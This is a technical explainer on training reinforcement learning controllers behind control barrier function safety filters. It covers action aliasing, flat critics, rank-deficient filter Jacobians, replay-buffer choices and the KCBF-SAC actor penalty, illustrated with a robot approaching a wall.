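# Training a reinforcement learning policy toward the actions its safety filter would accept

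## Actors, critics, safe actions and safety filters

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and on a real machine some errors cause damage. A common remedy is a safety filter, which checks each action the controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the motors. A good filter can prevent every crash during training without the controller learning to avoid them, because the controller can keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter catches. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that a controller trained this way may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, saw this in a simulated navigation task, where a controller trained with only a filter performed well with the filter but worse without it.

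Several training methods try to prevent this by pulling the controller's proposed actions toward ones the filter would accept. For example, some use an actor penalty, which is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. These methods draw on both reinforcement learning and control theory, which use different terms for overlapping ideas.

### The learning side

At each time step the system is in some state: for a robot, its position, its velocity and whatever else one needs to predict what happens next. The controller picks an action, such as a motor command. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The learner's target is the return, which adds up all future rewards with a discount:

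r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so that later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives a single action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution from which the learner draws an action. Drawing actions at random also helps the learner try different ones.

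When actions are continuous, such as motor commands, most modern algorithms train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from a state and a particular action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) lays out the standard updates. Training the critic reduces the squared difference between its estimate for the present state and action and a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action. To improve a deterministic actor, the algorithm uses the critic's slope to find which small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor's parameters to move its output that way. This slope is the actor's only information about which actions are good, so if the critic is flat or wrong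 for some range of actions, the actor learns nothing there or learns the wrong thing.

Algorithms also differ in what data they can use. An off-policy algorithm such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past transitions in a large replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, including transitions that older versions of the actor produced. An on-policy algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs fresh data from the current actor.

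With a safety filter, each step has two actions. The actor outputs the proposed action, and the filter passes the executed action to the environment. The difference between them is the correction, and the share of steps at which the filter changes the action is the intervention rate. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) run SAC behind a filter, store both actions in the replay buffer, and train the critic on the executed one.

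### Safe states and safe actions

A state can break no rule at present and still be unsafe, because a violation may already be unavoidable. Control theorists call the set of all states that break no rule at present the constraint set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall. But to stop in two feet it would have to brake at roughly 167 times the acceleration of gravity, which no car can do, so the crash can't be prevented.

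A safe set has to exclude states like that one. It is a subset of the constraint set that is also control invariant, meaning that from every state in it, at least one available action leads to another state in it. The system can therefore stay in the set forever, one step at a time. A filter that checked only the constraint set would accept every action the car took until the last instant, when there would be no safe action left to substitute. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the largest safe set for a small vehicle on a race track. As speed rises, the set of safe positions shrinks away from the track's edges, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

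A system can have many safe sets, and some are too small to be useful. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot in a static environment is perfectly safe if it never moves. The hard part is finding a safe set large enough for the robot to do its task. The largest, called the maximal safe set, contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure forever.

Whether an action is safe depends on the state. The safe-action set in a given state contains the actions that keep the system inside the safe set. An action outside the safe-action set may do no visible harm when the controller takes it. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a car that steers wrongly for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already have reached a state from which it must leave the road later.

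Every safe state has at least one safe action and usually many unsafe ones. A filtered robot can therefore stay in safe states even if its actor proposes an unsafe action at every step. If the robot never crashes, that is evidence that the filter works, but not that the actor has learned to propose safe actions.

### Control barrier functions

To use any of this at run time, a filter needs a quick test for whether an action is safe. A control barrier function (CBF) supplies one. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it, so that h works as a measure of remaining room. In discrete time, which suits computers that issue commands at fixed intervals, the test is

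h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(state), with η between 0 and 1, and above 0.

h is a CBF only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that passes this test. The actions that pass in a given state form the safe-action set that the filter enforces there.

If h starts at zero or above, it stays there, because h at each step is at least (1 − η) times its previous value, and neither factor is negative. After k steps, h is at least (1 − η)ᵏ times its starting value. The parameter η sets the fraction of the remaining room that the system may use up in one step, so η = 0.1 allows a tenth and η = 1 allows all of it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes η as controlling how aggressively the system may approach the boundary, with smaller values holding it further back.

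Given a safety test, the filter solves an optimisation problem to find the passing action closest to the proposed one, then executes it. If the proposed action already passes, the filter leaves it unchanged.

How hard the problem is to solve depends on the shape of the test. Wang and colleagues note that the discrete-time version is in general nonconvex, which makes it awkward to solve many times a second. It becomes easy when the next value of h depends linearly on the action, for then one can rearrange the test into a linear inequality a·u ≥ b, where u is the action and a and b depend on the present state. With a single such constraint, and no actuator limit in the way, Yang and colleagues use a closed form:

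executed action = u + a · max(0, b − a·u) / ‖a‖²

Here u is the proposed action, and b − a·u is the shortfall, the amount by which the proposal misses the constraint. If the shortfall is negative or zero, the maximum is zero and the action stays the same. Otherwise the formula moves the action in the direction of a, just far enough to meet the constraint exactly, which projects it onto the boundary of the safe-action set. For example, a robot heading diagonally toward a wall loses the excess part of its velocity toward the wall and keeps all of its velocity along the wall. With several constraints, or with motor limits that interfere, the filter has to solve a small quadratic program instead, which is still fast.

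Much of the literature states the condition in continuous time, where h may not fall faster than the rate αh. Yang and colleagues show that, in a simulator with time step Δt, this version gives the discrete condition with η = αΔt, up to an error that shrinks faster than Δt. They can therefore use the linear continuous-time test, and with it the closed form, in an ordinary discrete simulation.

### A robot and a wall

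A robot moves along a line toward, or away from, a wall at p = 1, where p is its position in metres. The action u is its velocity, which can be anywhere from −2 to 2 m/s and takes effect immediately. Each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the next position is p + 0.1u. The barrier function is the distance left to the wall, h = 1 − p, and η = 0.5.

Substituting into the condition gives

1 − p − 0.1u ≥ 0.5(1 − p), which simplifies to u ≤ 5(1 − p).

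That inequality is the safe-action set. In the form a·u ≥ b it has a = −1 and b = −5(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the limit is 1.0 m/s. If the actor proposes 1.8, the shortfall is −1.0 − (−1.8) = 0.8, and the filter executes 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. The correction is 0.8 m/s, in the direction of slower. The same proposal fares differently along the line:

| Position p (m) | Limit on u (m/s) | Proposed | Executed | Size of correction |
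|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 (above the motor's maximum) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Up to p = 0.6, the filter leaves every proposal unchanged. Beyond that point, an actor that keeps proposing 1.8 soon needs a correction at every step. Starting from 0.8, the robot covers half the remaining distance to the wall at each step, moving to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975, and never touches it. To someone watching only the robot's motion, the actor would appear to be driving carefully. At p = 0.8, the filter also changes every proposal above 1.0, up to 2.0, to exactly 1.0, an effect known as action aliasing.

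Suppose that at p = 0.8 a stochastic actor draws its velocity from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3. The mean is safe, but about a quarter of the draws exceed 1.0, and the filter corrects them. Whether such a policy counts as safe without the filter depends on whether one runs it with the randomness or, as Yang and colleagues do at deployment, with only the mean action.

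### Reachability, prediction and the perfect filter

Finding a valid h is often the hard part, and two other families of filter take different approaches. Reachability-based filters compute the maximal safe set. For every state, they calculate the smallest margin from failure the system would reach if the controller did everything it could to keep that margin large. The maximal safe set consists of the states where this value is not negative. The filter passes any proposal that keeps the system in this set and otherwise switches to the action that steers hardest away from failure. Predictive filters plan at each step, without describing the safe set in advance. They use a model to search for a sequence of actions that starts close to the proposal, breaks no constraint over a fixed horizon, and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. If the search finds such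 a plan, the filter executes its first action. If not, it can fall back on the plan it found a step earlier.

Wabersich and colleagues tested all of these filters on one simulated pendulum, with a command signal that pushed at full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. The reachability filter had a large safe set but switched abruptly near its edge, which made the torque chatter. A control barrier function filter removed the chatter but had a smaller safe set. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon had both a large safe set and smooth commands, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. With a 2-step horizon, it altered the commands more than any other filter tested. The choice of filter therefore changes which proposed actions need correcting, and by how much, even for the same robot and task.

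The natural standard of comparison is the perfect filter, also called the least restrictive filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by two requirements: the filter's output must always lie in the safe-action set of the maximal safe set, and any action the actor proposes from that set must pass unchanged. This definition determines when the filter intervenes, but not which safe action replaces an unsafe one.

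The filter in the running example is more cautious than a perfect filter. The robot can stop instantly, so its maximal safe set is everything up to the wall, and a perfect filter would forbid only velocities that carry it past p = 1 within one step. That limit is u ≤ 10(1 − p), the same as setting η = 1. At p = 0.8 it allows 2.0 m/s, so the proposed 1.8 m/s would go through and leave the robot unharmed, 2 cm from the wall. With η = 0.5, the filter overrides this harmless action, which gives a gentler approach and some margin for error. A proposal is therefore "unsafe" if it is outside the safe-action set of the filter in use, and a more cautious filter makes more proposals unsafe.

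"Least restrictive" also applies to individual steps, not to the whole run. In the pendulum experiment, Wabersich and colleagues included an idealised filter that was given all the commands in advance and minimised total interference over the run. It overrode the commands for about the first two seconds and then let everything through. A perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, works without future commands and would intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

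For most robots, nobody can compute a perfect filter. Hsu and colleagues report that the computation required by the standard numerical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about six, while a humanoid robot has dozens. Neural networks can approximate the filter for larger systems, but they no longer guarantee safety.

### What the guarantee depends on

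These filters place no requirements on the actor, so the proposed actions can come from a half-trained network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft went into a dive, and an automatic system of this general type took over, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The guarantee does require a correct model, a constraint that some available action can satisfy, and a safe starting state.

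The filter tests a next state predicted by its model, so errors in the model can lead it to accept unsafe actions. Suppose that a slope carries the robot an extra 2 cm toward the wall at every step and the model leaves this out. An actor that always proposes 1.8 starts 20 cm from the wall. The filter allows it to halve the gap, the slope takes another 2 cm, and 8 cm remain. The next step leaves 2 cm, and the one after that puts the robot 1 cm into the wall, even though the filter applied its condition correctly each time. Kushwaha and Biron protect against this by adding a margin ρ to the right-hand side of the condition. With ρ = 0.02, the limit tightens to u ≤ 5(1 − p) − 0.2, which exactly offsets the slope. They estimate ρ as a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the model's prediction errors on held-out data. They acknowledge that these data come from an earlier controller, and that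 the actor visits other states as it trains, where the errors may be larger.

The filter's prediction also starts from a measured state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the optimisation fails among a filter's requirements. A discrete-time condition covers only the sampled instants, so Wang and colleagues advise checking what happens between them.

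The robot on the line always has a feasible action because it can choose u = 0. If its motor could not run slower than 0.5 m/s forward, no action would satisfy the constraint past p = 0.9. Real filters face the same problem because of motor limits or model error. To keep the software from crashing, they allow a constraint violation ξ, called slack, which changes the constraint to a·u + ξ ≥ b and carries a heavy penalty. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the safety guarantee is lost at any step where ξ is above zero, so the filter may let unsafe actions through without producing an error message. Kushwaha and Biron therefore report how often ξ is above zero separately from how often the system violates its constraints.

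The starting state matters because the proof assumes h ≥ 0 there. In training, the simulator resets the robot to a random state at the start of every episode, and that state may not meet this condition. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a candidate state, check whether their predictive filter can find a safe plan from it, and draw again if it cannot. Drawing from the constraint set alone is not enough, because a robot can satisfy the constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. For example, a robot 0.2 m from a wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop if its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s², so no filter can prevent the collision.

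## Why a policy can train behind a filter without learning to be safe

The simplest way to use a safety filter is to leave it out of training. The actor learns in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and engineers add the filter when they move the actor to the real machine. But the actor may have learned to do the task in a way that depends on unsafe actions. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such an actor can do badly or fail completely once a filter blocks those actions, because it never learned a safe alternative.

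The filter executes the safe action nearest to the policy's proposal, but Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that this may not be the best safe action. Suppose a task needs 2 units of thrust from a pair of motors, and the actor has learned to take all of it from the left motor. If the filter caps the left motor at 1, the nearest safe action is 1 from the left and 0 from the right, which delivers only half the required thrust. The best safe action is 1 from each. For algorithms that choose the action with the highest critic value, Gros and colleagues recommend searching only among safe actions, instead of choosing first and projecting afterwards.

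The filter can also run during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared filtered and unfiltered training on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. The filtered runs broke no constraints, earned more reward early on, and converged about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster. This may be partly because a filtered learner has fewer actions to explore. The learner receives a state, an action, a reward and a next state, as it would without a filter. These data reflect what the filter did, but they don't mark any proposed action as unsafe.

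A designer can also include the filter's corrections in the training signal, for example through a reward penalty or an actor penalty like the one Kushwaha and Biron use. This adds information even though a learner behind a filter already experiences the filter's effects, because those effects reveal very little about how unsafe a proposed action was.

### The filter as environment or as policy layer

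Markgraf and colleagues distinguish two arrangements, according to whether the filter counts as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm needs no changes. In that environment, proposing 1.8 m/s at p = 0.8 produces 1.0 m/s, and the critic estimates the return that follows from the proposal.

If the filter belongs to the policy, it acts as the last layer of the actor network. The critic estimates the return from the executed action, and training has to pass the critic's slope backwards through the filter to reach the actor's parameters. This requires the filter's derivative, which is how much the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. Most filters solve an optimisation problem at each step, so the software gets the derivative by differentiating the conditions that the solution satisfies. *Safe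 Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), for example, uses a differentiable filter built on a learned network that predicts safety over a future horizon.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return from every state is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Any actor in the filtered environment produces the same motion as the actor and filter combined into one policy. Conversely, an actor in the filtered environment can reproduce any policy that outputs only safe actions. For each of those actions, it can propose anything that the filter maps to it, which always includes the safe action itself. The proof assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so that each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

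This argument does not determine which of the matching proposals the actor makes. If the best safe action lies in the interior of the safe-action set, the actor must propose that action to earn the optimal return. If it lies on the boundary, the actor can earn the same return by proposing any unsafe action that the filter projects onto it. So an actor that performs its task optimally behind a filter may still propose unsafe actions wherever the best safe action is on the boundary.

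### Action aliasing

In the example of the robot and the wall, the filter changes proposals of 1.1 and 1.9 at p = 0.8 to 1.0, so both move the robot to 0.9 and earn the same reward. Because of this aliasing, nothing in the data favours 1.1, although it exceeds the limit by only 0.1 and 1.9 exceeds it by 0.9.

Aliasing covers more of the motor's range as the robot approaches the wall. At p = 0.8, it covers proposals from 1.0 to 2.0, a quarter of the range. One step at the limit moves the robot to p = 0.9, where the limit is 0.5 and aliasing covers three-eighths of the range. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. Projecting onto the boundary often left a small set of safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could make that set very small.

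With more than one action component, aliasing merges only some proposals. Suppose the robot moves on a floor, and its action is a velocity toward the wall and a velocity along it. The filter changes both (1.1, 0.5) and (1.9, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.5), but it changes (1.9, 0.3) to (1.0, 0.3), which takes the robot somewhere else. In general, the filter merges unsafe proposals that lie on the same line perpendicular to the boundary (the normal direction). At a corner of the safe-action set, where two limits apply at once, a wedge of proposals maps to a single action.

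### The flat critic

When the filter is treated as part of the environment, aliasing affects the critic. Markgraf and colleagues prove that an exact critic gives the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action. At p = 0.8, the critic's value may vary with the proposal up to 1.0, but it is constant from 1.0 to 2.0. A deterministic actor that proposes 1.9 therefore gets zero gradient from the critic and has no signal to raise or lower its proposal.

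This can hurt performance as well as safety. Suppose the robot should stop at a marker at p = 0.87, so that the best velocity at p = 0.8 is 0.7. The actor proposes 1.9, the filter reduces it to 1.0, and the robot overshoots the marker. The critic's slope at 1.9 doesn't show that a slower proposal would do better. The actor's proposal may still change, because updates for other states alter the same network weights, but those updates aim to increase the return in those states and could move this proposal in either direction.

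Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions, then let a deterministic policy follow the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, its proposals never entered the safe-action set, and even after projection they would have missed the best action. In a navigation task where the best unfiltered action was unsafe, the policy instead settled on an unsafe proposal directly outward from the best safe action. The filter changes such a proposal into the best safe action, so the executed behaviour was as good as possible, although the policy itself remained unsafe.

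### The rank-deficient Jacobian

Making the filter a layer of the policy avoids the flat critic, because the critic evaluates only executed actions. The gradient disappears in the filter's derivative instead. At p = 0.8 the filter outputs the smaller of u and 1.0, so its derivative is 1 for proposals below 1.0 and 0 for proposals above it. If the best velocity is 0.7 and the actor proposes more than 1.0, the critic's slope at the executed 1.0 correctly favors a lower velocity, but the chain rule multiplies that slope by zero before it reaches the actor.

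With several action components the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian. For the closed-form filter with one linear constraint a·u ≥ b, the Jacobian for an unsafe proposal is

I − aaᵀ / ‖a‖²

where I is the identity matrix. For the robot on the floor, a = (−1, 0), and the matrix has a single 1, for motion along the wall, and zeros everywhere else. It deletes the part of the gradient that points toward or away from the wall and leaves the rest unchanged.

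Gros and colleagues derived the general formula, which also covers curved boundaries. Only the gradient components along the active constraints pass through the filter, and none do if the constraints fully block the action. The Jacobian's rank is the number of independent directions that pass through. Walter and colleagues prove that for actions with d components and safe-action sets that are zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope), the Jacobian is the identity for safe proposals and has rank at most d − 1 for unsafe ones. For an unsafe proposal with a single component, as with the robot on the line, the rank is therefore zero. They add that if the best action is safe, the useful gradient can lie entirely in the direction the filter removes, and the optimisation then stays stuck indefinitely.

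### Why an imperfect critic can help

The zero in the Jacobian comes from exact differentiation, so it appears however well the critic has trained. The critic has to learn the flat region from data, though. The true curve bends sharply at 1.0, and a neural network tends to round off such a bend, so some slope carries over into the unsafe range. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic may ease the problem in this way. In their benchmarks, deterministic policies had more trouble converging with the filter as a policy layer than with the filter in the environment.

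The leftover slope is an error in the critic that can restart learning, but whether it also makes proposals safer depends on the task. If the best velocity is 0.7, the critic's value falls as the proposal approaches 1.0, and a rounded curve keeps falling slightly beyond that limit, so training moves unsafe proposals back down toward it. If the task rewards speed, the value rises toward 1.0, and the same rounding makes training move unsafe proposals further up.

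### Stochastic policies

A stochastic actor can learn without the critic's slope. Algorithms such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) draw an action, estimate how much better or worse it turned out than the average for that state, and make it more or less likely accordingly. This estimate is the advantage. A common way to compute it, generalised advantage estimation, starts from the one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + γv(xₜ₊₁) − v(xₜ)

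where r is the reward, x is the state, and v is a critic that takes only the state as its input. It then adds up the present and future errors, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum effectively reaches.

For these algorithms, Markgraf and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. δ is the same whether the action is labeled 1.9 or 1.0. The update also needs the probability of the sampled action, and both arrangements use the proposal's probability. Using the executed action's probability would be awkward because the filter moves all unsafe draws to the boundary, where an ordinary probability density does not exist. Gros and colleagues showed that using the proposal's density still gives an unbiased gradient. If both arrangements start with the same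 parameters and settings, every update is therefore identical, and so is the final policy. The proof does not extend to PPO or SAC, which modify the basic update.

Aliasing affects these policies too, since 1.1 and 1.9 have the same advantage. Randomness can even push proposals outward. Suppose the return at p = 0.8 rises in proportion to the executed velocity, and the actor draws proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. Raising the mean increases the executed velocity only on draws below 1.0, because the filter cuts the others back to 1.0 anyway. The upward push on the mean is therefore proportional to the share of draws below the limit:

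| Mean proposal (m/s) | Share of draws below 1.0 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.3 | 16% |
| 1.6 | 2% |

The push toward higher proposals weakens as the actor's mean rises, but it never reverses. The actor loses some speed on half its draws when its mean is 1.0, but gets the full 1.0 almost every time when its mean is 1.6. Because of the filter, the actor in this example gets a higher return by proposing speeds far above the limit, so its proposals become less safe as its return improves.

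### Which action to store

The learning algorithm has to record the proposed action, the executed action or both along with the reward. Krasowski and colleagues set out four options. For a proposal of 1.9 that the filter changes to 1.0, with reward r, they are:

| Option | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1.9 | r |
| Proposal with penalty | 1.9 | r minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 1.0 | r |
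| Both, as two records | 1.9 | r minus a penalty |
| | 1.0 | r |

A critic trained on plain proposals learns the filtered environment, including its flat region. Its training data correctly describe the robot together with its filter, where proposing 1.9 m/s at p = 0.8 leads to p = 0.9. Kushwaha and Biron object that the recorded next state did not result from the recorded action, which is true of the physical robot alone, since it never travelled at 1.9 m/s. Training the critic this way works only if the filter always responds the same way to the same state and proposal. A predictive filter that sometimes falls back on its previous plan breaks this condition unless the learner's state includes that plan. The critic's values also apply only to the filter it trained with. If someone later loosens or removes that filter, the critic will still value a proposal of 1.9 m/s as if the filter would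 reduce it to 1.0 m/s.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO have to record the action the actor proposed, because their updates depend on how likely the current actor was to choose the recorded action. At p = 0.8, the filter replaces every draw above the limit with exactly 1.0, a value that a normal distribution almost never produces. An algorithm that treats those executed actions as the actor's own choices therefore uses the wrong probabilities.

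Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on the quadrotor with five algorithms, including SAC and two versions of PPO, using ten random seeds for each. Recording executed actions helped when the filter projected unsafe proposals onto the nearest safe action, but hurt when it replaced them with random safe actions, most visibly with PPO. Random replacement tends to change the action more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the actor would have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposal with a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

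The same experiments weakly suggest that aliasing under projection makes actors rely on the filter. When the algorithms stored plain proposals, the intervention rate was much lower with random replacement than with projection. This is probably because projection turns an unsafe proposal of 1.9 into 1.0, which may be the best safe action available, whereas a random draw between −2 and 1.0 will usually be worse than what the actor could have picked. Under random replacement, an unsafe proposal therefore tends to earn less reward than a good safe one, even without an explicit penalty.

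Off-policy algorithms can also struggle when they train on the policy's proposed actions without information about the filter's corrections. Walter and colleagues trained SAC this way on a pendulum. It came close to the best performance by the first evaluation but later diverged, and its critic loss kept growing. They attribute the divergence to SAC's use of action probabilities, which they think outweighed the benefit of being off-policy.

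A critic trained on executed actions learns from real transitions, and Kushwaha and Biron show that it estimates the value of the actor and filter combined. But it has no data on unsafe proposals. At p = 0.8, its training data include no velocity above 1.0, so its output for 1.9 is an extrapolation. Gros and colleagues note that a critic that is accurate only for safe actions may assign its best value to an unsafe one.

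Critics that estimate safety instead of return can have a similar blind spot. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a bag-handling robot with a safety critic that trains on actions from a cautious policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic therefore rarely evaluates actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which the filter has to assess at deployment.

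The missing data do no harm if the algorithm evaluates the critic only at executed actions, but then the gradient has to pass through the filter, where it loses its normal component. Kushwaha and Biron avoid that loss by evaluating the critic at the unfiltered proposal during the actor update, even though the critic trained only on executed actions. If the critic has learned that faster is better up to 1.0, it may well extrapolate that 1.9 is better still. For proposals in that range, the actor penalty has to push the policy back toward the limit, and it has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever the critic extrapolates.

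## The actor penalty, step by step

Kushwaha and Biron's actor penalty is part of a method called Robust Koopman-CBF SAC (KCBF-SAC). The method learns a model of the robot from data, builds a safety filter on that model, and trains SAC behind the filter with the penalty added to the actor's loss. The parts were not new, and the pair's earlier survey, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), had already described both methods that add barrier terms to the policy's loss and filters that use slack.

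### A linear model and a margin for its errors

KCBF-SAC uses a linear model so that the filter's constraint is linear in the action. Most robots have nonlinear dynamics, but a longer description of the state can sometimes make them linear. Suppose x becomes 0.9x at each step and y becomes 0.5y + x². The x² makes the second rule nonlinear. But x² shrinks to 0.81 of its value at each step, so tracking x, y and x² as three separate quantities gives an exact linear model. This is the idea behind Koopman models, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman.

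Real robots rarely work out so neatly, so Kushwaha and Biron settle for an approximation. They describe the state by its original coordinates plus 32 bump-shaped functions of them, and call the longer list z. From 10,000 transitions under random actions, they fit matrices A and B so that

next z ≈ Az + Bu

They then write the barrier function as h = c·z + d. With the model and the error margin ρ, the CBF condition becomes a·u ≥ b, where

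a = Bᵀc and b = (1 − η)h + ρ − (c·Az + d)

The vector a gives the effect of each action component on the next h. The bracketed term in b is the model's prediction of the next h for a zero action, so b is how much the action has to add to that prediction.

For the robot 0.2 m from the wall, with η = 0.5 and no margin, h must be at least 0.1 after the next step. A zero action would leave h at 0.2, so the action may reduce it by at most 0.1, which gives b = −0.1. Each 1 m/s of velocity reduces h by 0.1 per step, so a = −0.1. Dividing both by 0.1 gives a = −1 and b = −1, the form used earlier for this robot. An exact filter returns the same action in both forms, but the actor penalty changes by a factor of 100.

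Kushwaha and Biron compute ρ from 2,000 held-out transitions. They count only the part of each error that changes h, so a bad prediction of an irrelevant joint angle doesn't tighten the filter. Even on representative data, a 95th-percentile margin leaves about one step in twenty uncovered. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that covering a whole run of 1,000 steps and two barriers with 98% probability would require a margin that fails on at most one step in 100,000, and 2,000 samples are far too few to establish a rate that low.

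### The filter and the training loop

For a proposed action u, the filter looks for the executed action v and the slack ξ that minimise

½‖v − u‖² + wξ², subject to a·v + ξ ≥ b, ξ ≥ 0 and the motor limits.

The weight w is 10,000 in every experiment. Because the cost of slack is quadratic, the first sliver of slack is almost free, and the filter uses a little of it whenever it intervenes. With one constraint and no motor limit in the way, the filter makes this fraction of the full correction:

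2w‖a‖² / (1 + 2w‖a‖²)

For the robot at the wall, 2w‖a‖² is 200, so the filter makes 99.5% of the correction and executes 1.004 m/s instead of 1.0. The difference is harmless here, but the fraction depends heavily on the size of a.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The actor draws a proposed action, the filter computes the executed action, and the robot moves.
2. The replay buffer stores both actions, the reward and the next state.
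3. The critic trains on the executed action. For its target, the algorithm draws a proposal for the next state from the current actor, filters it, and evaluates the critic at the result.
4. The actor trains on fresh proposals for the stored states, without any filtering.

The third step solves one small optimisation problem for every sample in a batch of 256. The fourth step needs only a and b, which take little compute to calculate. No gradient passes through the filter, so its rank-deficient Jacobian has no effect.

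### The penalty and its gradient

In the fourth step, the algorithm minimises the average of

α log π(u|s) − Q(s, u) + λ max(0, b − a·u)²

over the stored states s and the proposals u. The first two terms are the ordinary SAC loss. The log-probability term rewards the actor for staying random, with a weight α, and Q is the lower of two critics' estimates. The last term is the actor penalty. It squares the shortfall, and with several constraints it adds up the squares. Kushwaha and Biron fix λ at 1.

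At p = 0.8, a proposal of 1.8 m/s has a shortfall of −0.1 + 0.18 = 0.08 m, because the robot would end the step 2 cm from the wall instead of the required 10 cm. The penalty is 0.08² = 0.0064. Its slope with respect to the action is −2a(b − a·u) = 0.016, so training lowers the proposal. The slope is 0.002 at 1.1 m/s and zero at 1.0 m/s or below. Proposals of 1.1 and 1.9 m/s therefore get different penalties, even though they look identical in the data from the filtered robot.

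When the action has several components, the penalty moves the proposal along a, perpendicular to the boundary. The filter corrects in the same direction, and a gradient passing through the filter loses its component along a. The penalty supplies this missing part of the signal without any data from unsafe actions, because the model alone determines a and b.

The penalty also affects some actors whose average proposal is safe. For example, an actor with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3 exceeds the limit on about a quarter of its draws. Each of those draws adds to the penalty, so training lowers the mean, the standard deviation, or both. SAC also rewards randomness, which counteracts the drop in standard deviation.

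Kushwaha and Biron describe this term as a soft pull toward the safe-action set, which doesn't confine the actor to that set. They don't claim that each update improves the policy relative to other policies that propose only safe actions, because adding a penalty to SAC's update is not the same as optimising within the safe-action set. Instead, they offer the measured intervention rate as evidence.

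The penalty pulls the actor only weakly toward the limit. Suppose the critic's value rises by 0.01 for each extra 1 m/s, including at speeds above the limit. The penalty's slope grows by 0.02 for each 1 m/s above the limit. A deterministic actor settles where the two slopes cancel, at 1.5 m/s, so the filter has to correct it at every visit. If the critic's slope is 0.02 or more, the actor proposes the motor's maximum of 2 m/s.

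### Shortfall and distance

A designer could instead penalise the squared distance between the proposal and the safe-action set. With the same robot, wall and filter, a proposal of 1.8 m/s is 0.8 m/s from the set, so the penalty is 0.64 and its slope is 1.6, both 100 times larger than before. With this penalty, the actor in the last example would settle at 1.005 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s.

The factor follows from geometry. To make up a shortfall of s, the shortest move is along a, and each unit of movement in that direction raises a·u by ‖a‖. The distance is therefore s/‖a‖, and

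squared shortfall = ‖a‖² × squared distance.

The slopes differ by the same factor, 0.1² = 0.01 for the robot. With several constraints, the sum of squared shortfalls is not related to the distance so simply, but each term still includes its own factor of ‖a‖².

The size of a depends partly on arbitrary choices. If a designer measures h in centimetres instead of metres, a and b grow by a factor of 100 and the penalty by 10,000, although the safe set hasn't changed. We therefore can't assume that a λ that works for one barrier function will work for another.

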